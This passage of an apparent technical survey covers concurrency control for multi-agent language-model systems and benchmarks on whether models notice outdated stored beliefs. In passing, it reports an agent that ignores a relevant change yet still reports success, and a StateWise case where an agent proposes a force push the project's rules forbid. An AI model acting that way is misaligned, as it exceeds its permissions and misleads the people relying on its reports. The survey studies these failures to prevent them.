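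| 3 | tool-effect reordering | a website goes live before its database exists | release effects in the order the model requested them |
| 4 | phantom tool | an agent calls a tool that somebody removed while the model was generating | check the tool again at commit, or use a saved copy of its definition |

Khan notes that 23 other orders of the levels would be equally valid. The two remedies at level 4 would have different effects if an administrator removed a tool to withdraw a permission. A saved copy would let the agent keep using the tool, while a check at commit would stop the agent.

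Stale generation has an exact definition. Operation $i$ by one agent suffers from it if another agent's operation $j$ wrote a cell $c$ that $i$ had read, and

$$read_i < write_j < write_i, \qquad value_i(c) \neq value_j(c),$$

where the first part compares times and the second compares what $i$ read with what $j$ wrote.

A snapshot doesn't prevent this. The travel agent read 14 June when that was the right date, so its reading matches the snapshot. The user then changed the trip date while the agent wrote a booking, so there were no conflicting writes to detect. A snapshot guarantees that an agent's readings were all true at one moment, but the agent commits later. Khan confirmed with a model checker that snapshots allow stale generation, and proved that in any run without it, everything an operation reads must either stay unchanged until the operation commits or have a value that no write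 in the meantime has altered.

Serializability doesn't prevent it either, because the same booking and new date could have resulted if the agent had finished before the user changed the trip. Level 1 is stricter because it requires the agent's information to be current at commit. Kung and Robinson's simplest version, which validates one transaction at a time, also meets this requirement.

Khan used Verus, a checker for Rust programs, to prove that a runtime at each level prevents the anomalies that level is meant to rule out. The runtimes for level 1 have had the most use with real models. For level 2, Khan collected 600 sessions in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor followed it and a supervisor could retract it; supervisors retracted 120 plans. When Khan replayed those sessions without protection, the executor's result remained after every retraction. The level 2 runtime removed it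 every time, as the proof implies.

Khan reproduced tool calls taking effect out of order in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Its standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one turn at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. With simulated delays, GPT-4o-mini's calls took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 never had the problem, because it requested one tool at a time. The transcript listed the results in the right order even when the calls had taken effect in the wrong order, so a developer couldn't detect the problem by reading it.

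### Live sessions and their cost

To measure stale generation, Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three workloads and three strategies. In the first workload, an editor and a reviewer both read a document and then changed it. In the second, a planner wrote a plan before an executor read it. In the third, a reporter wrote a ticket, then a triager set its priority, and then an engineer resolved it. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation.

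| Strategy | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Reporter, triager and engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation with checked reads | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan built these workloads to provoke or suppress conflicts, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The 100% rate was inevitable because the editor and reviewer had to read the same document before either could write. In the editor-and-reviewer sessions, both forms of control reached zero by dropping the reviewer's change every time, so no review, stale or not, got into the document.

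The 3% comes from a gap in the snapshot strategy, which checked an operation's reads only if the operation also wrote something. In three sessions, the triager read a ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared memory, and the reporter then rewrote the ticket. Kung and Robinson closed this gap in 1981 by treating the answer to a query as a write.

The snapshot strategy added almost no overhead compared with no control, both with GPT-4o and when Khan repeated all 900 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller test with matched sessions, the one clear difference was that the planner and executor used about 8% more tokens with the snapshot strategy. Locking also added almost no overhead in two of the workloads. In the pipeline workload, it added 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude, where the median session took 21 seconds instead of 10.5.

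Khan also varied the amount of conflict directly, in 155 matched sessions with GPT-4o-mini. The extra tokens for optimistic checking followed a straight line:

$$\text{extra tokens} \approx 0.1\% + 108\% \times \text{abort rate}.$$

Each abort therefore requires about one repeated generation, and an abort rate of one half increases token use by about 54%. Locking used hardly any extra tokens in this test, but with 16 agents the estimated running time grew several-fold. Khan's sessions lasted seconds and cost a few cents at most. An agent that works for an hour should have a higher abort rate, because others have far more time to change what it has read. Lyu and colleagues also compared locking and optimistic control in their tests of CoAgent.

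Outside these workloads, stale generation depended almost entirely on whether agents had shared state they could change. Khan wrote six scenarios modelled on the example programs for two popular frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. It also did not occur in any of 600 recorded runs from MAST, a public collection of multi-agent failures. However, Khan's software could read only about half of that collection, and in few of those runs did an agent read shared state before writing to it.

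### The lost to-do list in deer-flow

Lost updates are easier to find in real software. A May 2026 bug report for deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance, describes a to-do list that was visible while an agent worked but vanished when the run ended. The application is built on LangGraph, where the steps of a program share named fields, and by default each new value written to a field replaces the old one. A later step returned an update with no value for the list, which overwrote the list.

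Khan reproduced the bug on unmodified LangGraph, where two test items disappeared without an error message. When Khan added deer-flow's rule for merging updates to the field, both items survived. Khan also proved that a field that appends every update to the earlier ones never loses a contribution. But deer-flow's fix then conflicted with another component, which declares the same field with a different type, and removing the fix brings the bug back.

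Locking each write would not have saved this list, because the later step would have waited for the lock and then written the same empty value. Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory, is a better case for version checks. Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and add the next step to it. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error. A version check would have rejected those writes and let the agents try again.

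### The assumption of deterministic generation

Khan's detector flags a run when the value an agent read differs from one that another agent wrote before the first agent committed. To conclude that the first agent would have acted differently with the newer value, Khan has to assume that generation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Software that replays a model's recorded outputs after a crash meets this assumption, but most agents don't, because they sample their outputs. The proofs about detection and prevention don't need the assumption, because they concern only recorded reads and writes.

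Khan measured how much the assumption matters by giving agents the newer value and asking again. The reviewer changed its decision in all 43 flagged cases, and the engineer in 18 of 33. The editor, which wrote its text without really using what it had read, changed its decision in none of its 100 cases. The 100% rate for the editor and reviewer therefore covers 143 flagged cases, of which only 43 affected a decision. Flagging can also understate the risk, because a run with no flagged reading doesn't show that the next run of the same prompt will be safe.

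Kung and Robinson's definition makes a similar assumption by treating each transaction as a fixed function. A restarted agent may choose a different plan and access different files, so a retry can create conflicts that the first attempt didn't have.

### How many failures are concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue in a position paper that many failures researchers blame on poor communication between agents are really failures of concurrency control, and that designers should prioritize them. They cite failure rates between 41% and 87% on popular multi-agent benchmarks. They also cite CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% when its agents worked in separate copies of the code, 55.5% when they shared one copy, and 57.2% with a single agent.

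The CAID result supports Yang and colleagues well, because only the agents' isolation differs between the first two figures. Their wider count is weaker evidence. They attribute the misalignment between agents in MAST, 36.9% of its failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state, but Khan found no stale generation in the part of MAST that the detector could read. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since Yang and colleagues count an agent's inbox as shared state, while Khan looked only at tool calls. Still, calling a misunderstanding between two agents a stale read doesn't show that a lock or a version check would have prevented it.

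Yang and colleagues also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because a conflict becomes nearly certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are. That is true if the agents keep using the same objects, but Cursor later had hundreds of agents pushing code to one branch with few conflicts, after it changed how it divided the work.

### Serial runs, divided work, and fork and merge

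The simplest way to get a serial order is to run the agents one after another. This gives up all the speed of parallel work, and it doesn't stop people or ordinary programs from changing things while the agents run. The loss of speed may matter less than it sounds, since in CAID a single agent did slightly better than a team working in a shared copy.

Dividing the work reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them, as the canary run showed. Cursor's later design relies heavily on this approach. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes planners that split a project into parts and hand out tasks, and workers that each complete one task in their own copy of the code without communicating with other workers. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

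Those separate copies are an example of fork and merge, in which each agent works on its own branch, a parallel version of the project, and the system combines the branches afterwards. This resembles optimistic control because the agents don't wait for each other and the system checks their work at the end. But an ordinary text merge compares only what the agents wrote, so, like snapshot isolation, it can miss a conflict when one agent relies on something that another has changed. The price cache and the bulk update that Xia and colleagues described are a case of write skew, because both programmers worked from the old code and changed different parts of it.

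Version checks can miss even conflicting writes. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code agents working in separate copies of a project. Each created a database change numbered 267, with the same filename but different contents, and the second silently overwrote the first. A version check inside either copy would have missed the conflict because the number was still unused there.

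A stricter merge accepts one branch at a time and tests the combined program before accepting the next. This catches every conflict that the tests cover, but the other branches have to wait. Cursor had an agent that reviewed and merged everyone's work, and removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor now tolerates a small, steady number of errors, and Lin recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot and repair it before release.

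That works for a program nobody has released yet, because a later commit can correct an earlier one. It would not work for payments or deleted tables. Sun and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids merging. Several agents attempt the same task in isolated copies, and the system keeps only the best result and discards the rest, even when no agent has made a mistake.

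## Can agents repair their work when told of a conflict?

Locks and optimistic control resolve every conflict by making one transaction wait or start again, because a database can't determine whether a changed value matters to the transaction that read it. A language model often can, and Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system depends on that ability. When one agent changes something that another has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the second agent's context and lets both carry on. The second agent decides whether its plan still works and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.

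Many notices need no response. An agent can ignore one about a new line in a log, for example, and lose no work.

The canary run did need a repair. With CoAgent, A's correction to geo took effect 15.7 seconds into the run, and B received a notice with the new image. B read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and fixed it with one command 6.4 seconds after A's change, leaving the rest of the canary's configuration as it was. With optimistic control, all three of A's repairs conflicted with B's initial survey of the whole cluster, so B threw away about 32 seconds of work. The full run took 32.8 seconds with CoAgent, 50.2 with the agents running one after the other, 53.1 with locking and 63.7 with optimistic control. With no control it took 31.8 seconds but left the canary on the bad image.

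### Why telling everyone can loop for ever

The simplest design would notify every agent that has read an object whenever another agent changes it. Lyu and colleagues show that such a run may never end. Suppose agent A has to set $x$ to half of $y$, agent B has to set $y$ to half of $x$, and both numbers start at 16. If A goes first, the result is $x = 8$ and $y = 4$. If B goes first, it is $x = 4$ and $y = 8$. Now let them run together:

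| Step | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Each writes half of what it read | 8 | 8 |
| Each hears of the other's write and repairs its own | 4 | 4 |
| Each hears of the other's repair and repairs again | 2 | 2 |
| The same again | 1 | 1 |

Each agent responds correctly to its notice, but this makes the other agent's number wrong. The halving never stops if the agents use fractions. If they round down to whole numbers, they stop at 0 and 0, which neither order could have produced.

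CoAgent prevents the loop by giving each agent a rank at launch and sending notices only to agents with later ranks. Suppose A ranks first. Both agents read 16 and write 8, as before. B then receives a notice that $x$ is 8 and changes $y$ to 4. A receives no notice of this change because B ranks after it. The run ends with $x = 8$ and $y = 4$, as if A had finished before B started.

This also works with more agents. The first-ranked agent never receives a notice, so it can finish. After that, nothing can disturb the second-ranked agent, so it can finish too, and so on through the ranks.

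### Reads, writes and notices in rank order

CoAgent's protocol keeps a list of the writes to each object, sorted by the rank of the agent that made them. The first rule concerns reads. If agent $j$ has rank $\sigma_j$ and reads object $o$, it gets

$$read_j(o) = M(o, \sigma_j),$$

where $M(o, \sigma_j)$ is the value that results from taking $o$'s initial value and applying, in rank order, every write so far by agents ranked no later than $j$. Lyu and colleagues call this a filtered read. If B had written $y = 8$ before A first read $y$, A would still have received 16.

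CoAgent saves a copy of a file after every write and reads from the appropriate copy. It can't copy a list of running programs, so it records the output of the listing command after every write. An arbitrary database query has to run on the live database, so CoAgent undoes the later-ranked agents' writes, runs the query, and notifies those agents, which decide whether to repeat their writes.

Under the second rule, writes take effect immediately because a live cluster has no private copy to hold them in. A write is late if a later-ranked agent has already written to the same object. Suppose a stock count is 10, agent A has to double it, agent B has to add 5, and A ranks first. The count should end at 25, but if B writes first, the count becomes 15, and doubling that would give 30. CoAgent undoes B's addition, lets A double 10 to 20, and notifies B, which can then add its 5 again.

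A late write doesn't always require an undo. If A is ranked before B, and A sets a price to 50 while B sets it to 40, the price should end at 40 whichever write arrives first. When A's write is late, CoAgent adds it to the list and leaves the live price at 40. An agent ranked between A and B would still read 50.

Under the third rule, notices go only to later-ranked agents that have read the changed object. Each notice arrives before the agent's next step, and the agent may keep, change or withdraw what it has done. An agent that has finished its task may still have to reopen it, so CoAgent delays the agent's commit until the agent has dealt with every notice.

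### Undoing a write, and holding back what nobody can undo

An agent can't always work out afterwards how to reverse a change, because a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. Every CoAgent tool that makes changes that can be undone therefore has three parts. The first saves that information, the second makes the change, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves the database's structure and rows. CoAgent discards the saved information when the agent commits.

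Emails and payments cannot be undone. Whoever registers a tool that sends them marks it as unrecoverable, and CoAgent does not run it until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. CoAgent then signals the waiting agent to proceed, since no earlier-ranked agent can still change the information the action relies on. The first-ranked agent never waits, but the last may wait for all the others.

Undoing an action can also do damage if somebody else has changed the object since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, restored an agent's saved copy of a file after another writer had edited it. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other writer's edit. Dropping a table the agent had created also erased a row somebody had added to it. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, preserved a later edit to a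 separate paragraph and deferred overlapping edits.

CoAgent protects its own agents from this by undoing later-ranked writes first, starting with the last. But it has no record of changes that people or programs make outside it, so an inverse could still erase those changes.

Deciding which tools are reversible also takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings differed from ratings derived from the tools' built-in labels for 118 of 481 tools. The draft ratings may be wrong, so this isn't an error rate for the labels, but a system that relied on the labels alone would hold back a different set of actions.

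### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

Lyu and colleagues give a proof sketch that a CoAgent run is serializable in rank order if three assumptions hold:

1. Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone, starting from whatever state the earlier-ranked agents left.
2. Every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and stays within that tool's declared footprint, and each agent deals with its notices before acting again.
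3. An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and redoes exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The third assumption depends on the model's judgment. The first also depends on how capable the model is, but anyone who gives an agent a task already assumes the agent can do it alone.

The proof compares the real run, which includes notices and undone writes, with an imaginary run in which every operation happens once, at its agent's place in the order, and every read returns the correct value. The writes in the two runs match because CoAgent puts them in rank order, but the reads match only because of the third assumption, that an agent that repairs its plan correctly ends up where it would have been if it had read the new value in the first place.

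The second half of the proof uses a graph with an arrow from one agent to another whenever an operation by the first has to come before a conflicting operation by the second. The uncontrolled canary run had arrows in both directions, which no serial order can satisfy. In the imaginary run, every arrow points from an earlier rank to a later one, so they can't form a cycle. Running the agents in rank order therefore gives the same outcome.

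This guarantee applies once every agent has finished and no notices are outstanding. Before that, a customer or a monitoring program may read a value that CoAgent later undoes.

### Results on ten contended workloads

To test the protocol, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab. For each task, they designed a conflicting task for a second agent. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash, and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

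| Method | Correct runs | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Deadlocks or aborts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 13% | about 1.5× | about the same | none |
| Locking | far more than with no control | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | far more than with no control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | about 5% below serial | 1.4× | 1.15× | none |

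Locking gave almost no speedup because both agents usually read widely at the start, which led to the same kind of deadlock as on the doctors' rota. Optimistic control was slower than running the agents one after the other, and on the worst workload it used 2.33 times as many tokens.

In five of the 100 CoAgent runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they tested only one model on these workloads. Even for that model, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and the ten repetitions of each workload may not be independent.

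The 71-task ToolSmith test also measured time and cost, on a cluster that agents could otherwise control only through a command line. Both the agents with tools and the command-line agent used the larger DeepSeek v4 pro and had at most 40 rounds per task. CoAgent took 4,910 seconds and cost $0.64, including the ToolSmith's work, while the command-line agent took 6,118 seconds and cost $0.75. All 12 tools that made changes had a working inverse. But each task had only one working agent, so this test doesn't measure how well agents repair conflicts.

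### Why Khan measured lower costs

Khan found that snapshots with checked reads, a form of optimistic control, added at most about 8% to token use in ordinary sessions. In Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent tests, optimistic control added 83%. Much of the difference probably comes from how often agents had to start again. Khan's sessions included workloads with almost no conflict, while Lyu and colleagues chose every pair of tasks to conflict.

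In Khan's formula, extra tokens come to about 108% of the abort rate. The CoAgent tests averaged 0.95 aborts per run across two agents, or about 0.48 per agent. If we treat each agent's whole task as one generation, the formula gives a rough estimate of 51% more tokens. More frequent aborts could therefore account for over half of the 83%.

The rest may come from how much work an abort discards. Khan's agents read a few named memory cells and generated a short response, while an agent on the cluster had to repeat its survey, reasoning and commands after an abort. In Khan's editor-and-reviewer sessions, the software also dropped the reviewer's conflicting change instead of having the reviewer redo it, so those sessions didn't include the work of finishing both jobs.

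The two studies also use different baselines. Khan compares guarded runs with unguarded ones, and Lyu and colleagues compare them with serial runs. The choice of baseline hardly affects the token comparison, because unguarded agents used about as many tokens as serial ones, but it greatly affects the time comparison. Unguarded runs were about 1.5 times as fast as serial runs, so locking took roughly 44% longer than unguarded runs, optimistic control 61%, and CoAgent 7%.

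Khan also timed 270 GPT-4o sessions and found no slowdown distinguishable from normal variation in the model's response time. However, the tools were simulated, and Khan had preset the chance of an abort at 20% for locking and 5% for snapshots. The study shows that concurrency control adds little time when conflicts are rare, which doesn't contradict the slow runs on the cluster.

A third measurement falls between these results. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, had several agents remove an outdated argument from Django's code. A plan that ignored some of the dependencies between tasks was about 40% faster than sequential work but produced errors. They gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and ran 1.23 times as fast as sequential work, with a similar number of tokens. But the planner needed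 a failed run to find those dependencies, so a first attempt takes more time and tokens than these figures suggest.

### When the repairing agent is wrong

When an agent receives notice of a change, it may misjudge whether the change matters. Reacting to an irrelevant change wastes effort and may spoil correct work. If the agent ignores a relevant change, its old result stays in place and it still reports success. CoAgent can't distinguish this mistake from a sound decision to do nothing. Later-ranked agents may then build on the bad result, and they receive no notice because the result hasn't changed.

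Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, give some reason for caution about harder tasks. They interrupted six models partway through web tasks with a new message from the user. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks. This result isn't comparable with CoAgent's 5%, because Opus 4.5 is an older model and its failures include failures at the web task itself as well as failures to adapt. The messages also told the agent directly what the user wanted, whereas a CoAgent notice reports only that an object has a new value.

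Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between telling an agent only to retry, which requires little of the model, and giving it details of the conflict, which let it adapt if it is capable enough. Mraz and colleagues want deterministic software to provide the guarantee, whatever the model does. They suggest letting agents repair their work, then accepting the result only if it satisfies the application's invariants. In the canary example, checking that both deployments have the same image would catch an agent that had ignored its notice.

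Software can also judge whether a change matters if somebody writes down in advance what to check. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from CoAgent's, presents ATR, a system that does this for actions awaiting execution. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. ATR stores the conditions for the refund as short programs and reruns the relevant ones when something changes.

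| Change while the refund is waiting | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | keep the refund |
| The customer's display name changes | update the name and keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item was not defective | make a new plan |
| The limit falls to £50 | block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | block the refund |

ATR gave the expected response in all 210,000 test runs. But those runs repeated only 15 cases, used no language model, and took their expected responses from the same written rules as the software. The test therefore shows only that the software follows its rules. ATR suits refunds, where a company knows the conditions beforehand. It would be harder to use for an open-ended repair job, where the agent discovers what matters as it works.

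### When a footprint is wrong

If a tool's declaration omits an object the tool reads, the agent using the tool isn't notified when that object changes. If the declaration omits an object the tool writes, no agent is notified of that change. CoAgent's second assumption fails in both cases, and even a model with perfect judgment can't repair a conflict it isn't told about.

In the ATR tests, Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly left out the one link that connected a critical fact to the waiting action. When they omitted it in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions. Almost every missing link led to an error because nothing else in the system would have caught the mistake.

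Declaring too much is safer than declaring too little, because a CoAgent agent can dismiss an unnecessary notice and continue. Tool authors who aren't sure which parts of a cluster a command reads can therefore declare the whole cluster. However, each extra notice uses tokens and gives the model another chance to misjudge.

Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs, instead of relying only on what a tool's author expected the tool to read. That would have put geo's image in B's footprint without anyone declaring it. A still wouldn't have learned that its list of faulty deployments was incomplete, unless the system also recorded the search that produced the list and checked whether a new deployment would match it.

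## Do language models notice when a stored belief is out of date?

CoAgent and ATR rely on a notice that an object has changed. If no notice arrives, the agent has to infer from what it reads later that an older belief no longer holds.

Noticing that a stored belief is out of date takes several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It may know that a stored value is stale, and say so when asked, but still use that value in a task. It may also look up the current value only when told to. Most experiments measure what models know and how they act on it, and few measure whether they check the current value.

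### Implicit conflict

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies implicit conflicts, in which new information makes a memory out of date without anybody saying so. For example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes for now.

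Let $v_o(a)$ be the value that an old message gave to some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they commute. A new message $m_n$ conflicts with it implicitly if

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \lnot v_o(a),$$

which means that the new message and general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ together imply that the old value is wrong. In addition, no message since the old one may have said so outright, as "I no longer cycle" would.

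In half of the test scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For instance, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as in the broken leg example. With Reiter's method, someone has to write down these indirect effects in advance, but here the model has to infer them from general knowledge.

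The inference isn't always certain. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but they might be on holiday. For direct questions, the scoring allows for this by accepting any answer that recognizes the old belief may no longer hold.

### Three questions about a cyclist

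STALE has 400 scenarios, which language models wrote and people reviewed. Each places the two messages among 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens in total, and comes with three questions, making 1,200. For the cyclist, they are roughly as follows:

- State resolution is a direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
- Premise resistance is a request that takes the old belief for granted: since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they try tomorrow?
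- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request that mentions neither cycling nor the injury: what is the best way to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow?

The table averages the two kinds of scenario.

| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
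| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested without a memory system. The most common failure was accepting an outdated premise, even among models that answered correctly when asked directly. One system said that the user had moved to Austin, then gave advice about Seattle neighbourhoods when a request assumed that the user still lived there.

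Most models didn't mention the leg injury, even though the scoring accepts any answer that acknowledges it. The omission is partly excusable, because a request that begins "since the user rides every day" is the newest statement about the user and could mean that the leg has healed.

The scores for ordinary requests may be slightly too low. Another language model marked the answers, and when people checked 80 of its decisions on these requests, they disagreed with seven. In all seven, the model had rejected an answer that they accepted.

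### What CUPMEM adds

Software that stores and retrieves memories didn't solve the problem by itself. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems with GPT-4o-mini, and the best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. On the ordinary requests, it retrieved the new message 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of its answers were still wrong when it did. When a new message came in, LightMem often found the old entry that conflicted with it, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so the old and new entries stayed in memory together.

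CUPMEM, their own prototype, tries to settle the conflict when the new message arrives. It files beliefs in a fixed set of slots, such as current location or usual way of commuting, and works through three steps after each session:

1. A model extracts what the session implies about the user's present circumstances.
2. The system collects older beliefs that the change might affect. It looks in the same slots and in related ones, since a health problem can affect a commute, and also takes a limited number from elsewhere.
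3. A model decides whether to keep each belief, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.

When a question arrives, CUPMEM checks what the question presupposes against these decisions, and the model answers from the beliefs that are still current. The "unknown" option is useful in cases such as a broken leg, which rules out cycling but doesn't show how the user now gets to work.

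CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains on outdated premises and direct questions. On ordinary requests it reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without CUPMEM. It also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test by adapting the scenarios with indirect effects so that an agent rejoins a team after others have changed things. On a subset of these, CUPMEM with a Qwen model scored 80.6%, the highest of the five methods compared. It used about 2 million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as the simplest methods.

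These results are encouraging, but Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM for the failure that their test measures. They fixed its slots before the evaluation and didn't take them from the test's list of topics, but the slots still describe a person's everyday life. An agent that manages a cluster would need different slots, and somebody would have to know in advance which slots affect which others.

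### Newer models and unstated premises

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 400 scenarios, and it scored 37.5% with the same judging model as the original test. This score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Sonnet 5 saw only a short selection from each history, and that selection included both relevant messages in only 58% of scenarios. Its results still followed the earlier pattern, with 45% of the direct questions right, about half of the ordinary requests, and only 17% of the questions with an outdated premise.

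Sun and He also explain why errors on ordinary requests are hard to catch. If a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, the draft answer may assume the user is still in Seattle without saying so, and a checker that goes through the draft's claims finds nothing to correct. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated premise in every answer to a question that stated the premise, but in only 38% of answers to ordinary requests.

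Their system therefore also lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change, even if the draft doesn't mention it. With GPT-5.5 as judge, this check and the rewriting that followed raised Sonnet 5's score on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%. But the system also rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and scored 72.3% on STALE, which seems a better tradeoff.

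In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), five models, including Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also better at recognizing that memories conflicted than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the user to clarify.

### A remembered path across the ice

People can disagree about which stored beliefs a broken leg makes out of date. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by using FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice and dies if it steps into a hole. The agent had one memory entry for each of the 64 cells, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Sun and Zhang then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which made about 14% of the entries stale in the main test. The agent saw the whole current grid at every step, so it never needed the memory.

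They first asked six models which memory entries were stale. The memory was always text, but the current grid was either a written list of cells or an image. They report F1 scores, which reach 1 when a model flags every stale entry and no others. With the written list, four models averaged above 0.88, and the other two, both small InternVL3 models, did much worse. With images, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped by 0.13, GPT-4o's dropped by 0.60, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067.

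GLM-5.1 described the image as matching the memory even where the image showed a hole, and reported complete confidence every time. It flagged "safe" entries about equally often whether the cell was ice (5.0%) or a hole (4.5%). Sun and Zhang conclude that the model could see the cells but deferred to the memory. I don't think the figures show this, because a model that couldn't read the image and relied on the memory instead would produce the same figures.

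Four of the models then played the game from the written list. The table shows the share of games that ended in death after clusters of cells had changed. Each figure is based on 250 games.

| Model | No memory | All 64 entries | Entries judged stale removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

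In one game, GPT-4o followed an outdated memory entry to cell (5,4), which had become a hole, and died at step 9. From the same start with that entry removed, it went around the hole and reached the goal at step 26. With no memory at all, it survived but ran out of time.

Removing stale entries helped, but giving GPT-4o perfectly accurate labels did not measurably improve results further. The remaining deaths probably came mostly from how it chose its moves. In a smaller test with images, removing entries gave no consistent benefit because most of the models couldn't reliably tell which ones were stale.

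The game shows that an old note can outweigh evidence the model can currently see. It can't show whether memory is useful, because the grid already contained everything the agent needed. The size of the effect also varied widely, and the most affected model, GPT-4o, is now old.

The date on a note can also affect whether a model trusts it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. All but the smallest model ignored a plain version of the note. When the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar and more trustworthy, the largest model followed it every time. Trusting the later date is usually sensible, so the error comes partly from the record. An agent that copies an old value into a new note can cause the same error, unless it also records when somebody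 last observed the value.

### One wrong record about a branch

Tests with personal facts and constructed games don't closely resemble the work most agents do. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that keep records about a project between tasks. In the paper's example, a record lists a branch as unprotected, although the project's rules now forbid anyone to overwrite the branch's history. The agent relies on this outdated belief about its permissions and proposes a force push, which would replace the shared history with its own version.

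They call a record decision-critical if changing it alone changes the proposed action. If $P(T,S)$ is the action that the model proposes for task $T$ given records $S$, and $I_r(S)$ is the same set with record $r$ changed or removed, the condition is

$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq P(T,S).$$

A record can meet this condition and still be correct, so the StateWise system has to check its truth separately:

1. It changes or removes one record at a time and asks the model to plan again, to find the records that affect the action.
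2. It checks those records against the project with commands that only read. If the answer depends on what the developer wants, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects the wrong records in the store, keeps the old versions as history, and has the model make a new plan.
4. It checks the new action against safety rules and permissions, and stops if a record it needs is still in doubt.

In the example, StateWise finds that the branch is protected and corrects the record. The agent then opens a pull request, which lets others review the change before it reaches the branch.

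Peng and colleagues ran 150 coding cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and altered a single record in each.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Record correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Record wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

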